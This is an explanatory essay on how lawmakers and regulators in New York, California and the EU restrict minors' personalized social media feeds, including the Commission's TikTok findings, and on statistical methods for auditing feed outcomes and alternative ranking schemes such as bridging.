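New York and California have passed laws that give minors a less personalized feed unless a parent consents otherwise. New York published the final rules for its SAFE for Kids Act on 28 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Without verifiable parental consent, a covered platform may not give users under 18 an "addictive feed" or send them notifications at night. When the state proposed the rules, WIND-AM's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape* reported that minors' feeds on apps such as TikTok and Instagram would contain only posts from accounts they follow.

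New York's law covers a platform if personalized feeds account for at least 20% of user activity, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General* adds that this share is measured over six months. A regulator can check it from usage records without inspecting the ranking model. But a platform at 21% could escape the law by moving a small part of its activity out of those feeds. The rules also set standards for checking age, and a platform can't reliably identify minors without asking many adults for proof of age too.

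The main legal objection to such laws is that ranking posts is speech, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. NetChoice's *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, a statement from a trade group for technology companies, argues that they are "categorically unconstitutional". The courts have not gone that far. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices as protected expression when the platform applies its own standards to users' posts, but the majority expressly left aside feeds that respond only to how users behave. In September 2025, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court declined to suspend California's restrictions on minors' feeds while the case continued. It did not decide whether the restrictions are constitutional, but held that NetChoice hadn't shown they were unconstitutional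 across the board, and that claims about a particular company's algorithm depended on facts about that company.

Whether the law can restrict a feed may therefore depend on how the feed works. A company that points to its editorial rules may have a stronger claim to be expressing its own view than one that says its model simply learns what each user wants, but it also takes more responsibility for the result.

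Meta's settlement with American states avoids this question because Meta agreed to the terms. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the terms include limiting teenagers to 60 minutes a day on each platform. Part of what Meta pays depends on whether the rest of the industry adopts similar measures, which gives Meta a reason to want its competitors bound too.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

A design duty requires a company to change how its product works. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA impose general duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has used them twice in 2026 to press TikTok for such changes. The table compares the two sets of preliminary findings.

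| | Addictive design, 6 February | "Rabbit holes", 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Design at issue | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations | Repeated recommendation of similar videos, for example about sadness, isolation or body image |
| Alleged gap in TikTok's risk assessment | Signs of compulsive use, such as minors' time in the app at night | How the algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes |
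| Safeguards the Commission thinks ineffective | Screen-time tools and parental controls | Measures to vary the feed, and the "not interested" button |
| Evidence | TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to questions; published research; interviews with experts | Internal documents and data; about 20,000 videos, analyzed with psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts |
| Changes suggested | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences, improve controls, test regularly |
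| TikTok's answer | "Categorically false and entirely meritless" | "Fundamentally inaccurate" |

The February column is based on the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), and TikTok's answer comes from Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). The November column draws on Martin and on Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), which quotes the press release at length.

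The February case concerned the whole app. The Commission argued that TikTok keeps "rewarding" people with new videos, which puts them into an "autopilot mode" and weakens their self-control. It thought the screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss and the parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that teenagers use it after midnight far more than any other platform. These figures are worrying, but they measure heavy use and don't show whether the app's design causes it. Some of those teenagers might stay up late with any app. An A/B test that switched off infinite scroll for some users would show how much of the time they spend on TikTok is due to that feature.

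The November case concerned the ranking itself. The Commission believes TikTok's algorithm treats repeated watching or liking as a sign that a person wants more, even when the subject is weight loss and the person is vulnerable. The German group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) ("EU Commission discovers the rabbit hole at TikTok"), adds that people also like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticize later. Tapping "not interested" may not outweigh the time the person spends watching, and Commission officials told reporters that the effect of tapping it wears off.

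Martin reports that officials also said their tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as the "what I eat in a day" genre. Each video might be harmless alone, so the alleged harm lies in the sequence, which investigators can observe without knowing what produced it. They still needed TikTok's internal documents and data, and the work took two and a half years.

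#### How well TikTok measured its own safeguard

TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to stop the feed from showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem through repetition. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how TikTok's 2025 risk assessment supports dispersion. TikTok doesn't specify in the assessment how much repetition dispersion allows. It rates the remaining risk as "Medium", partly based on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the removals don't show whether a user still gets a series of videos on the same theme.

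TikTok may have had much better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with everyone else would show how far the changes reduced repetition, though Nasca's death can't show whether they would have helped him. Holdout groups like this one also raise an ethical problem, because a company that expects a safeguard to work leaves the people in the group without it while measuring the effect.

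#### What the proposed changes would do

A recommender can use viewing time as a response that the model predicts and the score rewards, or as an input that helps predict other responses. A platform could remove it from the score and still use it to predict likes. Someone who lingered on dieting videos might then keep getting them, because people with similar viewing times often like them. A useful order would have to specify which use it forbids. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act has a similar gap. It would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement to choose what children see, so a ranking that gave 99% of its weight to engagement and 1% to a survey might comply.

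The Commission hasn't made a final decision on either set of findings. On 30 November the European Commission (2026) still described the November finding as preliminary. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that the Commission could already order interim measures if users face serious harm. In July 2026 the Commission also reached preliminary findings on addictive design at Instagram and Facebook. MediaPost's headline, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026), makes those findings sound final.

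### Setting a limit and testing against it

Isola argues that whether a safeguard works depends on outcomes, such as how often and for how long a feed repeats a harmful theme. A regulator could write the acceptable outcome into a rule and let the platform's engineers decide how to meet it. The same test would apply even if they changed the model. This suits feeds well because ranking is a continuous design choice, which makes it hard to police after the fact, as Franck and Peitz (2026) observe about platforms in general in *Recommendation Power*.

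Suppose the rule says that videos about self-harm may make up no more than 2.5% of what a platform recommends to minors. An inspector draws 1,000 recommended videos at random from the logs, and reviewers find that 30 of them, or 3%, are about self-harm. The standard error is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.0054, or 0.54 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 3%, or about 2% to 4%. The limit lies inside this range, so it is unclear whether the platform has met the rule.

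The rule therefore has to state who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove a breach, the bottom of the interval has to be above 2.5%, and this platform passes. If the platform must prove compliance, the top has to be below 2.5%, and this platform fails. Putting the burden on the platform gives it a reason to pay for a bigger sample. If the true share is 3%, the regulator would need about 8,000 videos for an 80% chance of proving a breach, which is a small number for anyone with access to the logs.

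The calculation assumes that the videos are independent, but rabbit holes tend to make videos in the same feed alike. Suppose the 1,000 videos come from 20 feeds, 50 from each. Statisticians measure how alike the items within a group are on a scale where 0 means no more alike than items from different groups and 1 means identical. At a value of 0.2, the 1,000 videos give only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 93, independent ones. The interval then runs from roughly zero to 6.5%. An inspector should therefore take a few videos from each of many feeds.

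Labelling errors can matter even more. Suppose only 1% of the videos are about self-harm, and the inspector uses a classifier that flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05, or nearly 6%, of all the videos, so a platform that complies with the limit will seem to have far exceeded it. The inspector can correct for this by having people check a sample of the labels, as long as they agree on what counts as a video about self-harm.

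An average can also hide the people the rule is meant to protect. A share of 3% could mean that every teenager sees a few such videos, or that they make up 1% of the feed for 97% of teenagers and about two-thirds of it for the other 3%. A better rule would limit the extremes, for example by requiring that no more than one minor in 1,000 have a feed with more than a fifth self-harm videos. An inspector wouldn't need to know in advance which teenagers were vulnerable. If the inspector checked 3,000 randomly chosen minors' feeds and found none over the limit, they could say with 95% confidence that the platform met this rule.

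### Comparing two feeds

Some rules concern what a feed responds to, which a single percentage can't express. *Regulating Algorithmic Filtering on Social Media* (2021), by the MIT computer scientists Sarah Cen and Devavrat Shah, proposes a test for rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for input x and input x′". The auditor chooses pairs of inputs that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, obtains a feed for each, and checks whether the feeds differ by more than chance would explain. The auditor can use hypothetical users and needs neither the code nor real people's data.

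A ban on using viewing time fits this form. Two accounts like and follow the same things, but one lingers on dieting videos and the other doesn't. Each then receives m videos. If the auditor looks only at the share about dieting, the test finds a breach when

(p₁ − p₂)² / [p(1 − p)] ≥ 3.84 × 2/m

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two feeds and p is the share in both together. The number 3.84 sets the risk of accusing a compliant platform at 5%. If 24 of 200 videos are about dieting in the first feed and 10 of 200 in the second, the left side is 0.07² / (0.085 × 0.915), or 0.063, and the right side is 0.038. The platform fails, and the auditor has found this out without knowing how viewing time reached the ranking.

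Cen and Shah's general version compares what a very impressionable user would conclude from each feed. They also ask how much such a rule would hurt the platform, and find conditions under which the harm is small. Having varied content helps a lot. If a platform has many kinds of videos that a person would enjoy, it can satisfy the rule without recommending things that nobody watches.

A platform passes this test if both feeds are equally full of dieting videos, so an auditor would need a limit on the share of such videos as well. The auditor also has to allow for the number of tests, since a compliant platform would fail about five out of 100 by chance at the 5% significance level.

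### Changing what the ranking rewards

A regulator that discourages ranking by engagement has to consider what platforms should optimize for instead, a question Stray and colleagues raised in 2022. The Commission's answer for TikTok is stated preferences, but these have problems too. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should refuse someone's explicit request for dieting videos if it infers that the person has an eating disorder. They also note that a control with no effect can make users more satisfied, so user satisfaction doesn't prove that a control works. Milli and colleagues found on Twitter that feeds built from stated preferences can also be more one-sided.

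Bridging-based ranking, a term from the technologist Aviv Ovadya, favors posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of.

| | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Post 2 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

A ranking by average approval puts post 1 first, while a ranking by the lower figure puts post 2 first. To gain reach under the second ranking, a party would have to write posts its opponents could accept, whereas Facebook's 2018 formula rewarded the opposite.

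The best-known system of this kind is X's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to posts. It uses a form of matrix factorization to predict each rating:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Training sets all these numbers from the ratings alone. If people on one side like a note and the other side doesn't, the viewpoint term explains most of its ratings, and its helpfulness figure stays low. A note gets a high helpfulness figure, and X displays it, when people with opposing viewpoints both rate it well. Nobody labels the viewpoints, and swapping plus and minus on all the viewpoint numbers wouldn't change any prediction. But the helpfulness figure, which decides whether X displays a note, has a fairly clear meaning, and that is rare for a number in a learned model.

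Bridging is easier to apply to notes than to feeds because raters answer a direct question about each note. In a feed, the system would have to infer approval from likes and replies, and a like can mean many things. Bridging can also bury a small minority's justified complaint if the majority dislikes hearing it. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that changing the ranking can reduce hostility, but they tested a filter for hostile posts, not a bridging formula.

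### Gaming, speech and chronological feeds

Companies have an incentive to improve any published measure instead of the feed. If the limit covers self-harm videos in the main feed, a platform could narrow its definition of self-harm or move the videos to search suggestions, and creators could adopt new slang to avoid detection. The Commission has kept its specific testing methods secret for this reason. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but it's unfair to a company that wants to know what it must do. A sensible compromise would be to publish the rule and the definition but keep the sample and the test accounts secret, as a tax authority publishes the law without announcing whom it will audit. The regulator could also survey teenagers about what they see, which would reveal harmful videos that had moved to another part of the app.

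The objection about speech is harder to answer. The TikTok case concerns legal videos, and a government that can limit the share of videos about sadness could later limit the share about a protest. A limit on a subject also affects people who discuss it helpfully, such as someone describing their recovery from an eating disorder. Regulators can reduce the danger by writing rules about the mechanism that apply whatever a video is about, such as a ban on using viewing time to recommend videos. A limit on repetition of any subject would be just as neutral, but it would annoy people who like to watch cooking videos all evening. Rules with narrower targets require regulators to judge content more, so limits on particular subjects are easiest to defend for minors and for harms with good medical evidence, and hardest to defend for politics.

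Rules that push people toward chronological feeds also have drawbacks. In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, people with such feeds saw more political and untrustworthy content. Chronological feeds also favor accounts that post often. If someone follows ten friends who each post once a day and a news site that posts 50 times a day, the site takes up 83% of the feed. And a teenager who follows only dieting accounts will see only dieting posts, even without a recommendation algorithm. Article 38 doesn't require strict date order, so a platform could keep the news site from dominating the feed by limiting how many posts each account contributes, which doesn't involve profiling anyone.
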